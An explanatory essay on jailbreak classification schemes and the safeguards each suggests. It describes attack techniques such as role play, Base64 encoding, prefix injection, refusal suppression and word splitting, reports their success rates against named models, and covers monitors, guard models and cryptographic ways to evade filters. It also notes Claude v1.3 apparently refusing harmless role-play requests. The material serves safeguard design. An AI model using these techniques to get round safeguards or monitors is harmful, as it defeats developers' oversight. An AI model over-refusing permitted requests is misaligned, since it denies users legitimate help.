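# How jailbreak classification schemes shape the design of safeguards against them

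## Three ways to classify a jailbreak and the safeguard each suggests

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began to circulate on social media soon after its release in late 2022, and researchers have since described hundreds of techniques and classified them in several incompatible ways. The choice of classification affects how developers design safeguards. A safeguard has to work against prompts nobody has written yet, and a classification is in effect a guess about what those prompts will have in common with the old ones. For example, a developer who classifies an attack as role play will watch for role play, while one who attributes the same attack to a gap in the model's training will try to close that gap.

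### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the Internet. This gives it broad knowledge and fluency, along with whatever bias and toxicity the text contained. In instruction tuning, developers train it on good answers written by people, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next, in refusal training, they collect judgments about which of several answers is better and adjust the model toward the preferred ones, which for harmful requests are refusals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the aims of this stage as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The first two can conflict. Many developers also add an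 input filter, which checks the user's prompt, and an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack that starts with a prompt P the model would refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or training data and works only through the chat window. One of the paper's milder examples of P is a question about which tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign.

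To compare the three classifications, suppose a developer has trained its model never to give out a recipe for lemon cake. When a user asks for the recipe directly, the model refuses. The user then disguises the request in two ways. The new prompt tells the model to play a retired baker who has no secrets left to keep, and it writes the question in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into characters few people can read at sight. The model, in character, supplies the recipe.

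### Sorting by the pattern of the prompt

The simplest way to classify a jailbreak is by what the prompt looks like, such as whether it contains role play or an encoding. These pattern-level categories suited early research, which began with collections of prompts that people had already written. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) review the best known of these collections. They report that *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024) grouped 448 handcrafted jailbreaks into stylistic types such as disguised intent, role play and structured response. They also report that *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2024) analyzed about 6,000 prompts from actual use and found tactics such as injection (slipping in instructions that override the developer's) and deception used in combination.

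The lists have since grown much longer. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew on 932 security studies to build a taxonomy of attacks with 507 finest-level categories. Other researchers sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) divides 17 attack methods into six categories on this basis, including prompts people write by hand and prompts a search procedure finds.

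A pattern-level category suggests a filter for known patterns. The developer either writes rules or trains a classifier to tell a collection of jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Such a filter could stop the baker prompt even if it can't recognize requests about cake, and the developer can extend it whenever a new technique appears. But the filter relies on a prompt's surface form, which an attacker can change while keeping everything else, for example by replacing the retired baker with a museum guide or Base64 with Morse code. Harmless prompts can also share that form, as when a novelist asks for role play or a programmer pastes Base64.

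### Sorting by failure mode

Wei and colleagues asked why the model answers such prompts. They proposed two failure modes, which are weaknesses in training that would each explain why a whole class of jailbreaks works.

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the failure mode that arises when following instructions or continuing text naturally conflicts with refusing. Developers train one model toward several goals, and a prompt can force a choice between them. For example, an attacker can instruct the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In the pretraining text, a refusal would rarely follow such an opening, so that training favors continuing with the forbidden answer. Role play can apply the same pressure. Wei and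 colleagues cite the widely shared "DAN" jailbreak, which gives dense instructions for playing a character and has the model start its output with the character's name.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. This can happen because pretraining data is larger and more diverse than safety data. A large model picks up Base64 during pretraining and learns to follow instructions written in it, but the safety data probably contains no text that unnatural. The model can therefore read the question about the cake but has never learned to refuse a question in that form.

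Under this classification, the cake prompt exploits competing objectives through the baker and mismatched generalization through the encoding. Both diagnoses are hypotheses, because nobody can identify a failure mode just by looking at a prompt. Wei and colleagues tested their hypotheses by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

Mismatched generalization suggests broader safety training. Developers would train the model to refuse harmful requests in Base64, Morse code, rare languages and every other form it can understand. Since no one can list all of those forms, the alternative is a separate monitor that can read whatever the model can read. Competing objectives are harder to train away. More examples may shift the balance in the cases they cover, but the conflict lies in the training objective itself, and Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model will not resolve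 it. In principle, a monitor has an advantage here too, because its developers need not train it to be helpful to the person writing the prompt.

### Sorting by the content sought

Jailbreaks can also be classified by content category, which depends only on the harmful information sought, however it is disguised. The cake prompt asks for a lemon cake recipe, so it would belong to the same category if it were written in plain English or in Morse code.

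Hossain and colleagues show how sharply this differs from sorting by pattern. They applied 912 disguising strategies to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts, and assigned each prompt to one of 14 categories of cyberattack, such as malware or phishing. Six language models voted on the category based on the undisguised request, so all 912 versions of a request have the same label, however little they resemble each other.

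MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, labels the kind of harm (the "hazard") separately from the means of getting a model to produce it (the "attack"). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 24 harmful requests from each of eleven hazard categories, first worded plainly and then disguised. For plain requests, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, all eleven hazards fell between 14.78% and 22.66%. The requests were not a random sample of each hazard, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the narrower range is still informative. Models refused plain requests on some topics much more reliably than on others, and disguising the requests removed most of that difference.

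The corresponding safeguard is a content classifier, which a developer can apply to the prompt, the answer or both. Checking the answer is more promising, because an attack succeeds only if the model eventually produces the recipe, and a lemon cake recipe contains flour and lemons whatever persona the model adopts. Someone must decide in advance what to forbid, for instance by writing a "constitution" of content rules, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Some content will be hard to classify because it closely resembles what the rules forbid, as a lemon muffin recipe resembles one for lemon cake. The same problem arises in much of real chemistry and computer security. Disguise also remains a problem, since an attacker can ask for the answer in Base64. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark has a separate stage that detects and decodes such responses before scoring.

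### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Many authors say they classify jailbreaks by mechanism, but they often mean the attacker's technique rather than the reason it works on a model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), for example, defines seven families by their "primary mechanism" and names them after techniques such as impersonation, persuasion and encoding.

The MLCommons taxonomy is the most careful example, so it is the best one to check. MLCommons (2026) announced it in February as "mechanism-first", and the October benchmark adopted it unchanged. Its four families contain eight categories and seventeen leaves. Perturbation covers changes to the surface of a request, and Encoding Abuse covers hiding the request in an encoding or a rigid format. Overt Carriers covers open attempts such as override commands and personas, and Composition & Ordering covers the arrangement of pieces within one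 prompt. The leaves under Perturbation are small edits to characters, local paraphrase, "adversarial triggers" (reusable strings found by automated search) and paraphrases built to transfer between models.

These are techniques, and the rest of the tree also sorts prompts by technique. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) write that membership in a branch "depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt". They discuss causes, noting for instance that perturbations exploit weaknesses in how a system splits text into tokens and in how well it recognizes paraphrases, but they don't use causes to decide where a prompt goes. Placing some techniques that Wei and colleagues explain beside the MLCommons families shows the difference.

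| Technique | MLCommons family | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols | Perturbation | Mismatched generalization |
| Writing the request in Base64 | Encoding Abuse | Mismatched generalization |
| Splitting a sensitive word into fragments | Composition & Ordering | Mismatched generalization |
| Assigning a persona with many rules | Overt Carriers | Competing objectives |

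Jailbreaks from three families share one hypothesized cause. A developer who saw failures in all three might build three separate fixes, even though the failure mode suggests that a single gap in training caused all the failures.

MLCommons sorts by technique because a benchmark needs independent annotators to give the same prompt the same label. Otherwise, its success rates by category can't be compared from one release to the next. The taxonomy therefore assigns each attack to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. Prompts in which no technique dominates fall outside the taxonomy, and Maple and colleagues reserve them for a later version. The cake prompt, half baker and half Base64, would probably be one of them. Excluding these prompts is a real loss of coverage, since Shen and colleagues found combined tactics in prompts from actual use. The rule about observable properties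 is also hard to apply to paraphrases. The taxonomy separates those that someone made by hand for one prompt from those that an automated process made for reuse, but the finished text may not show which it is.

The October benchmark used twelve attacks, at least one from each of the eight categories, but its results exclude one that the automated judge could not handle. MLCommons publishes the taxonomy and the average results by category, but withholds the specific attacks, the transformed prompts and the code to prevent misuse and overfitting. Maple and colleagues expect that developers who knew the attacks could train against them and raise their scores without making their models more robust. The same concern applies to any safeguard built from a list of known patterns.

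The benchmark's results also show a limit of classifying jailbreaks by technique. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding attacks did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, but Maple and colleagues point out that the models may have failed to decode the requests rather than learned to refuse them. If so, a more capable model with the same safety training could give unsafe responses more often.

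The taxonomy of Peláez-González and colleagues starts instead from the model's training data, which it treats as a set of overlapping domains: the pretraining text and, within the later preference data, helpful responses and harmful ones. It places competing objectives in the overlap between helpful and harmful responses, and mismatched generalization in the regions of the pretraining text that the preference data doesn't cover. A third weakness, lack of robustness, applies to regions where developers supplied some harmful examples but too few, so a slightly altered prompt can still get through. A fourth category, mixed attacks, includes the cake prompt.

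Maple and colleagues, in the February paper, judge that this taxonomy meets one of their six requirements for a benchmark and that their own meets all six. That assessment is fair for labeling prompts, since an annotator cannot identify a gap in the training data from the text of a prompt. But it does not measure whether the taxonomy helps anyone design a safeguard, which is when knowing the cause of a failure is most useful. Unlike a label on a prompt, a proposed cause needs an experiment to support it.

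### How new is a new attack?

Developers rarely doubt that a safeguard will stop the attacks they built it from. The harder matter is how it does on others, and "others" covers a wide range. Suppose the developer of the cake-refusing model has trained a filter on prompts that combine a baker with Base64. Four degrees of novelty are worth keeping apart:

- New wording of a known technique. The baker gets another name and another life story, and the question stays in Base64.
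- A new variant. The attacker stays within a known family but changes the technique, for instance by using Morse code in place of Base64.
- An unseen family. The disguise is of a kind absent from the training data, such as splitting the question into innocent-looking fragments for the model to reassemble.
- An adaptive attack. Someone has developed the attack against this particular defense, by probing it and keeping whatever gets through.

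Researchers can test the first three with attacks held out of training. Adaptive attacks are defined by how the attacker works rather than by how strange the result looks, and a trivial rewording may be enough. (Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" a little more loosely, for any attacker who chooses a prompt based on the model's responses to earlier ones.) A held-out test measures how a safeguard handles attacks that happen to differ from its training data, but an adaptive attacker makes them differ on purpose. In the setting that Hossain and colleagues describe, the attacker can use local models and copies of harmfulness classifiers to refine prompts offline for as long as they like, without the defender seeing any of it.

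How new an attack is also depends on the classification. The fragmented question belongs to a family that the pattern filter wasn't built to detect. It is another case of mismatched generalization when classified by failure mode, and a monitor that can reassemble the fragments should catch it. It isn't new when classified by content, because it still asks for lemon cake. Each classification therefore implies a prediction that researchers can test. A content classifier should hold up against new disguises but fail on harmful content that its rules omit, while a pattern filter should miss new disguises but catch familiar ones, whatever content they hide.

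### Two rates that need each other

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content. In the MLCommons benchmark, it is the share of responses under attack that are unsafe. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

Either figure is easy to perfect alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and a model with no safeguards has a benign refusal rate near zero. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe", and their results show that this is a practical concern. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests in plain language. That could be real robustness. It could also mean that the models failed to understand the disguised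 requests, that the judge misread their answers, or that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the question is harmless. Every underlying request in the benchmark was harmful, so its scores don't measure how often the models refuse harmless questions that look like jailbreaks.

Because most requests are harmless, a filter that wrongly refuses only a small share of them can still block many legitimate users. If one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about 100 of them for each jailbreak it has a chance to stop. A low attack success rate can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

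Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, while others count only answers that fulfill the harmful aim. Judges also mislabel responses. On a set that people had labeled, the MLCommons judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the measured unsafe rate would then never fall below 37.9%, and it averaged 18.65% under attack. Presumably the labeled responses were harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. A difference of a few percentage points between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same judge scored both on the same attacks and someone also counted the harmless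 requests that each refused.

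## The 2023 test of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and the argument for safety-capability parity

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested their two hypotheses on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then among the most capable models available, and on OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three models are now obsolete, but the results still matter for safeguard design, mainly because Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 against one pattern of jailbreak, role play, and the researchers also tried many others.

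### Thirty methods and 349 requests

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls such as sending the harmful request unchanged. They built most of the others from the two failure modes, alone or in combination. Four were popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, including one called AIM.

The main test used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming records (red teamers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). Similar material had already informed the developers' safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse these requests. GPT-4 then wrote a second set, from which the researchers kept 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly. The researchers didn't look at these requests until data collection was over, and they tried only the three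 strongest jailbreak methods on them. The second set tests whether those methods work beyond the original 32 requests, but it doesn't test new methods.

The researchers labeled about 5,500 responses by hand as refusals, successes for the attacker (harmful and on topic), or unclear. "Unclear" covered misunderstandings, such as when a model misread an encoded question about unlicensed guns as one about unlicensed fonts and listed font websites. The labels don't record the quality of the answer, so a success means only that the model failed to refuse.

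The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which a selection of the methods succeeded.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM (role play) | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 0% | 56% | 66% |
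| The same, plus rules about writing style | 3% | 69% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes an attacker who tries a fixed list of methods until one succeeds. On the 317 new requests, the best single method succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude v1.3.

### Changing one part of a prompt

Prefix injection instructs the model to open its answer with a phrase of agreement. To test whether the phrase itself mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!", which a refusal can naturally follow. The attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6% on GPT-4, or from seven requests to two, and from 28% to 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude v1.3 resisted both versions completely, so its results don't show whether the phrase mattered.

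Refusal suppression gives the model a list of rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. When the researchers inverted the rules to invite apologies and disclaimers, the attack's success rate fell to zero on all three models. This is the cleaner of the two comparisons because both prompts are lists of rules about wording and differ only in the content of the rules.

Both results fit the competing-objectives hypothesis, but neither can establish that a conflict in training is the cause. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm the hypothesis only indirectly because the models were proprietary.

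The Base64 results fit the mismatched generalization hypothesis less neatly. The full attack encodes the request and also asks for an encoded answer, and it succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4. Encoding only the request succeeded on 9%, and encoding only the answer on 6%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the encoded request matters more, but the difference is three requests against two, and the order was reversed on Claude v1.3. The two halves together are clearly far more effective than either alone. If the attack worked only because safety training had never covered encoded requests, the form of the answer should make little difference. The researchers suggest that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. Their standard example of mismatched generalization therefore probably works for a second reason as well,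 which a developer who trained only on encoded requests could fail to address.

### Claude v1.3 and role play

AIM succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3. On the 317 new requests, it succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, so the comparison is a natural experiment on a safeguard guided by a pattern-level category, and the safeguard worked very well within that category.

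The paper overstates this slightly. Its text reports that every role-play attack failed, but its table shows one succeeding on 9% of requests (three of 32). That attack, which combines role play with a variant of prefix injection, succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-4, so the correction is small.

The protection did not extend to other attacks. The strongest combination of attacks succeeded on 84% of requests to Claude v1.3, a higher rate than on GPT-4, and for every request at least one method worked. Attacks that exploit competing objectives, the same failure mode as role play, also worked some of the time. Refusal suppression succeeded on 16% of requests, and a set of rules demanding short words and no punctuation succeeded on 25%. If Anthropic did train against role play, that training did not teach the model to resist competing objectives in general.

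The experiment has no proper control, however. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 came from different companies and differed in many ways besides their exposure to role play. Some attacks that involve no role play also never succeeded against Claude v1.3, such as asking for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden topic, which worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4. Anthropic may have trained against those attacks too, or the model may have been more cautious overall. General caution doesn't explain the whole pattern, because splitting sensitive words into fragments worked more often on Claude v1.3 than on GPT-4 (59% against 34%), and Base64 worked about equally often on both. Whatever the cause, Claude v1.3's complete resistance to one popular kind of attack did not predict how well it resisted other kinds.

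Claude's resistance may also have led it to refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues tested one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", with every attack method. They write that Claude refused it under the role-play attacks, though their appendix shows failures under only two of the four. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani et al., 2023) calls Claude's resistance superficial and adds that the model rejected harmless role play. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on a single question asked four times. The second is still plausible, since the survey also notes that jailbreak prompts collected from the Internet lie close to ordinary role-play prompts when a model maps both by meaning. But nobody measured how often Claude v1.3 refused harmless requests here, so it is impossible to tell whether it had learned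 to recognize harmful role play or just to avoid personas.

### A weakness that comes with ability

Base64 attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 Turbo (3%) than against GPT-4 (34%) because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, could not read the requests. The attack success rate alone does not show this, but the response labels do. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4 refused 66% and gave no unclear responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed the unicorn question in Base64, while GPT-4 answered it.

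Role-play attacks, by contrast, worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. AIM's success rate fell from 97% to 75%, and another persona prompt's fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 was more resistant to known jailbreaks, but a new ability exposed it to different ones. Wei and colleagues attribute the new weakness to scale, but the comparison can't isolate scale because the models differ in other ways, including the additional safety work OpenAI put into GPT-4. The unicorn question still provides strong evidence that the new ability explains the Base64 result.

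The 2023 researchers expected more capable models to be open to more attacks. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, but they thought a successor might. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. They put harmless science questions, mostly in biology, through 28 jailbreaks and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model they tested, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. This was partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic's current production classifiers stop most of these jailbreaks, so the result shows how useful a model's answers are after a successful jailbreak,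 not how often jailbreaks succeed.

### The argument for parity

From the Base64 comparison, Wei and colleagues drew a principle they call safety-capability parity, which holds that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their abstract speaks of a "need" for parity. The body of the paper is more careful and says only that it may be necessary. With one unstated assumption written out (the third line), the argument for monitors runs as follows:

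1. An attacker can put a request in any form the model understands, and ask for the answer in any form the model can write.
2. A monitor that lacks one of the model's abilities cannot tell what an exchange in that form is about.
3. A monitor that cannot tell what an exchange is about will let it through.
4. So every ability that the model has and the monitor lacks leaves a gap for attackers.

Suppose the developer of the cake-refusing model adds a small monitor that never learned Base64. A user sends the encoded question and asks for an encoded recipe. The monitor can't decode either one, so it detects no mention of cake and approves both. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a real case in which researchers disguised forbidden requests with a simple cipher. The filters on several commercial chatbots couldn't decode the requests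 and passed them to models that could.

Wei and colleagues expect the list of possible disguises to keep growing, so giving the monitor a Base64 decoder would address only one of them. New abilities can appear unpredictably, and models can find disguises themselves. When the researchers asked models to obscure a request in a way the models could still read, Claude v1.3 chose Base64 without being told to use it, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with symbols in place of letters. A more capable model might hide a message inside innocent-looking text, where even a human reviewer would struggle to find it.

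### Blocking what the monitor cannot read

The assumption that unreadable text gets through is the easiest to reject. Noticing that a prompt is unreadable takes much less ability than decoding it, and a developer could block all such prompts. That policy would have stopped the Base64 attack on GPT-4 without parity, but it would raise the benign refusal rate. A bakery's chatbot would lose almost nothing by refusing Base64, whereas a programming assistant that refused it would annoy its users every day. Products like the bakery's chatbot therefore don't need parity to stop attacks that look strange.

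Some attacks can look like ordinary prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this using a cryptographic time-lock puzzle. Anyone can lock a message in the puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set number of computing steps run in sequence. A filter much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to open it.

The puzzle looks like a string of random numbers, which a strict filter might block. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker hides the puzzle by using it in place of those numbers to generate a prompt that reads like ordinary, innocent text. The target model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and follows the hidden request. If time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot distinguish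 these prompts from innocent ones.

This theorem shows that a target model that unpacks such prompts can exist. Ball and colleagues construct one, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that any chatbot now on sale would do the same, or estimate how often ordinary filters fail. It does mean that a developer cannot guarantee that a fast prompt filter will protect every possible model, even if the filter blocks everything odd.

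### Why parity would not be enough

Safety-capability parity would enable a safeguard to understand a disguised request, but would not by itself make it refuse. The 2023 results already include a case of parity, because GPT-4 was acting as its own safeguard and so was exactly as capable as the model it protected. It read the Base64 requests without difficulty and still answered a third of them. In one published example, it decoded a request, restated it in plain English and then declined, so it could connect the disguise with the harm at least some of the time.

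A separate monitor does not have to be trained to be helpful, but someone still has to train it to flag the right things. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and that a developer who trusted such a filter might as well use it in place of the model. They also prove that an output filter can fail even when it runs longer than the model. That result applies where harm is hard to recognize, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. It is less relevant to a lemon cake recipe, which is easy to recognize once it is in plain text.

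A monitor can also fail because it lacks information rather than ability. *LLM Censorship* (2023), an early formal treatment of the subject, describes attackers who collect several permissible answers and combine them into a forbidden one. If a cake recipe were forbidden, for example, someone could still piece it together by asking about flour, lemons and oven temperatures on different days. A monitor that sees only one exchange at a time would miss this, however capable it is, because each answer is permissible on its own.

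Finally, the principle gives developers little help in building safeguards, because "sophisticated" might refer to size, computing time or particular abilities. Ball and colleagues measure computing time, while the examples from Wei and colleagues concern abilities, which don't always require more computing time. A tiny monitor with a decoder attached reads Base64 as well as the largest model does. The argument is more useful for finding holes, which a developer can do by listing what the model can read and write and checking whether the monitor can understand it. It doesn't settle whether to fill a hole with a larger monitor, a decoder or a rule against that kind of input.

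### Whether scale helps by itself

Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger will not, on its own, remove either failure mode. For competing objectives, they point to the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose methods GPT-4 built. In simplified form, that training maximizes

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to the pretraining text)

where the reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for refusing harmful requests, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Nothing in the formula depends on the model's size. At any scale, training gives up some safety for the sake of natural text if the exchange raises the total. They suggest that a real solution might have to build human values into pretraining.

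The formula shows a trade-off between the reward for refusing and the other terms, but it doesn't show that the other terms will often outweigh that reward. A large enough reward for refusing could outweigh them on nearly every prompt people actually write. The argument about mismatched generalization has a similar limit. A larger model can do more things, so safety training has more to cover, but how much it does cover has to be measured.

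Later measurements mostly support the narrow claim that size alone does not make models resistant to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly on classification tasks, by adding adversarial text to the input. Without safety training, results depended on the task. On movie reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. On spam detection, one model did worse than another one-fiftieth its size. Size helped more reliably once the researchers added adversarial training, because larger models learned from fewer examples and often resisted a new kind of attack better. But at every size they studied, attackers gained more than defenders from doubling their computing budget.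 The researchers think defenders could gain the advantage if models keep growing.

Comparisons between chatbots are cruder because the models differ in many ways, but they support the same conclusion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to deliberate spending by companies, for instance on separate classifiers.

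That spending has closed many of the gaps found in 2023. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed disguises on two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The disguises were much the same as in 2023 and included Base64, other ciphers, split words, role play and Wikipedia framing. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Both models are far more capable than GPT-4, so a more capable model is not necessarily more vulnerable to old tricks.

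Attacks that a second model rewrote after each refusal succeeded more often, at up to 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The examples Franco prints worked by giving a plausible reason for the request in plain language, not by encoding it. That looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, and it fits the prediction that competing objectives would be harder to train away. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1.

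## Guard models tested on attacks outside their training data

Wei and colleagues recommended monitors as sophisticated as the model they protect, but developers often add much smaller ones. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Many downloadable guard models have between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, so they need little compute to run beside a larger chat model. Their developers usually want them to classify by content category, however the user words the request. Whether a guard model does this depends on what it learned from its training examples.

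### How developers build a guard model

A developer starts with a harm policy, which lists the kinds of content the guard model should flag, such as weapons or fraud. Annotators use the policy to label thousands of prompts as safe or unsafe. The developer then fine-tunes an existing language model on the labeled prompts, continuing its training on this narrower task.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, describe the process for a very small guard based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used 12,233 unsafe prompts and 6,905 safe ones. The model converts a prompt into a list of numbers, and an added final layer converts those into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model to reduce

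loss = −log(probability given to the correct label)

which is close to zero when the guard is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. Other guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, write out their verdict as text and name the category of harm.

A guard's results also depend on its threshold, the probability of harm at which it blocks a prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), raising one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the share of harmless prompts it blocked from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also cut the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71.2% to 59.5%. One guard can therefore catch more attacks than another just because it blocks more prompts of all kinds.

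### What published prompts can teach a guard

A guard's training loss measures whether its labels are correct, not whether it has learned why a prompt is unsafe. Suppose the developer of the cake-refusing model trains a guard on a public collection of baker jailbreaks and uses ordinary customer emails as the safe examples. The guard can get every label right by blocking bakers. This problem is usually called *shortcut learning*, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a model's decisions may depend entirely on an artifact of its dataset. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that guards often relied on keywords that happened to accompany a label, and did much worse when the keywords changed.

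Fomin measured how much such problems could inflate test scores, using about 105,000 prompts from 17 public datasets. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, other attacks and harmless text. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by identifying its dataset. A second classifier, trained only to identify the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time.

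When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, Fomin's main classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%. Results varied widely, even between similar datasets. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was held out.

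This classifier worked from the internal activations of a Llama model, so it was not a typical guard. The experiment doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the score, and Fomin makes no causal claim. The experiment does show that a near-perfect score on prompts from familiar sources is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle prompts from other sources.

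Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, linked mistakes by WildGuard, a guard from the research institute Allen AI, to refusal wording in its training data. In that data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts carried the label "unharmful". The researchers tested three refusal phrases by adding them to 282 harmful answers, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one of the phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the answers, while unrelated sentences did so on fewer than 1%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were much less affected. Those guards also differed from WildGuard in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if WildGuard had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

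### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new prompts presented a request as part of some legitimate activity, such as academic research or a company's security testing. All nine guards that Young compared on the two sets were less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, which Young takes as a sign of better generalization.

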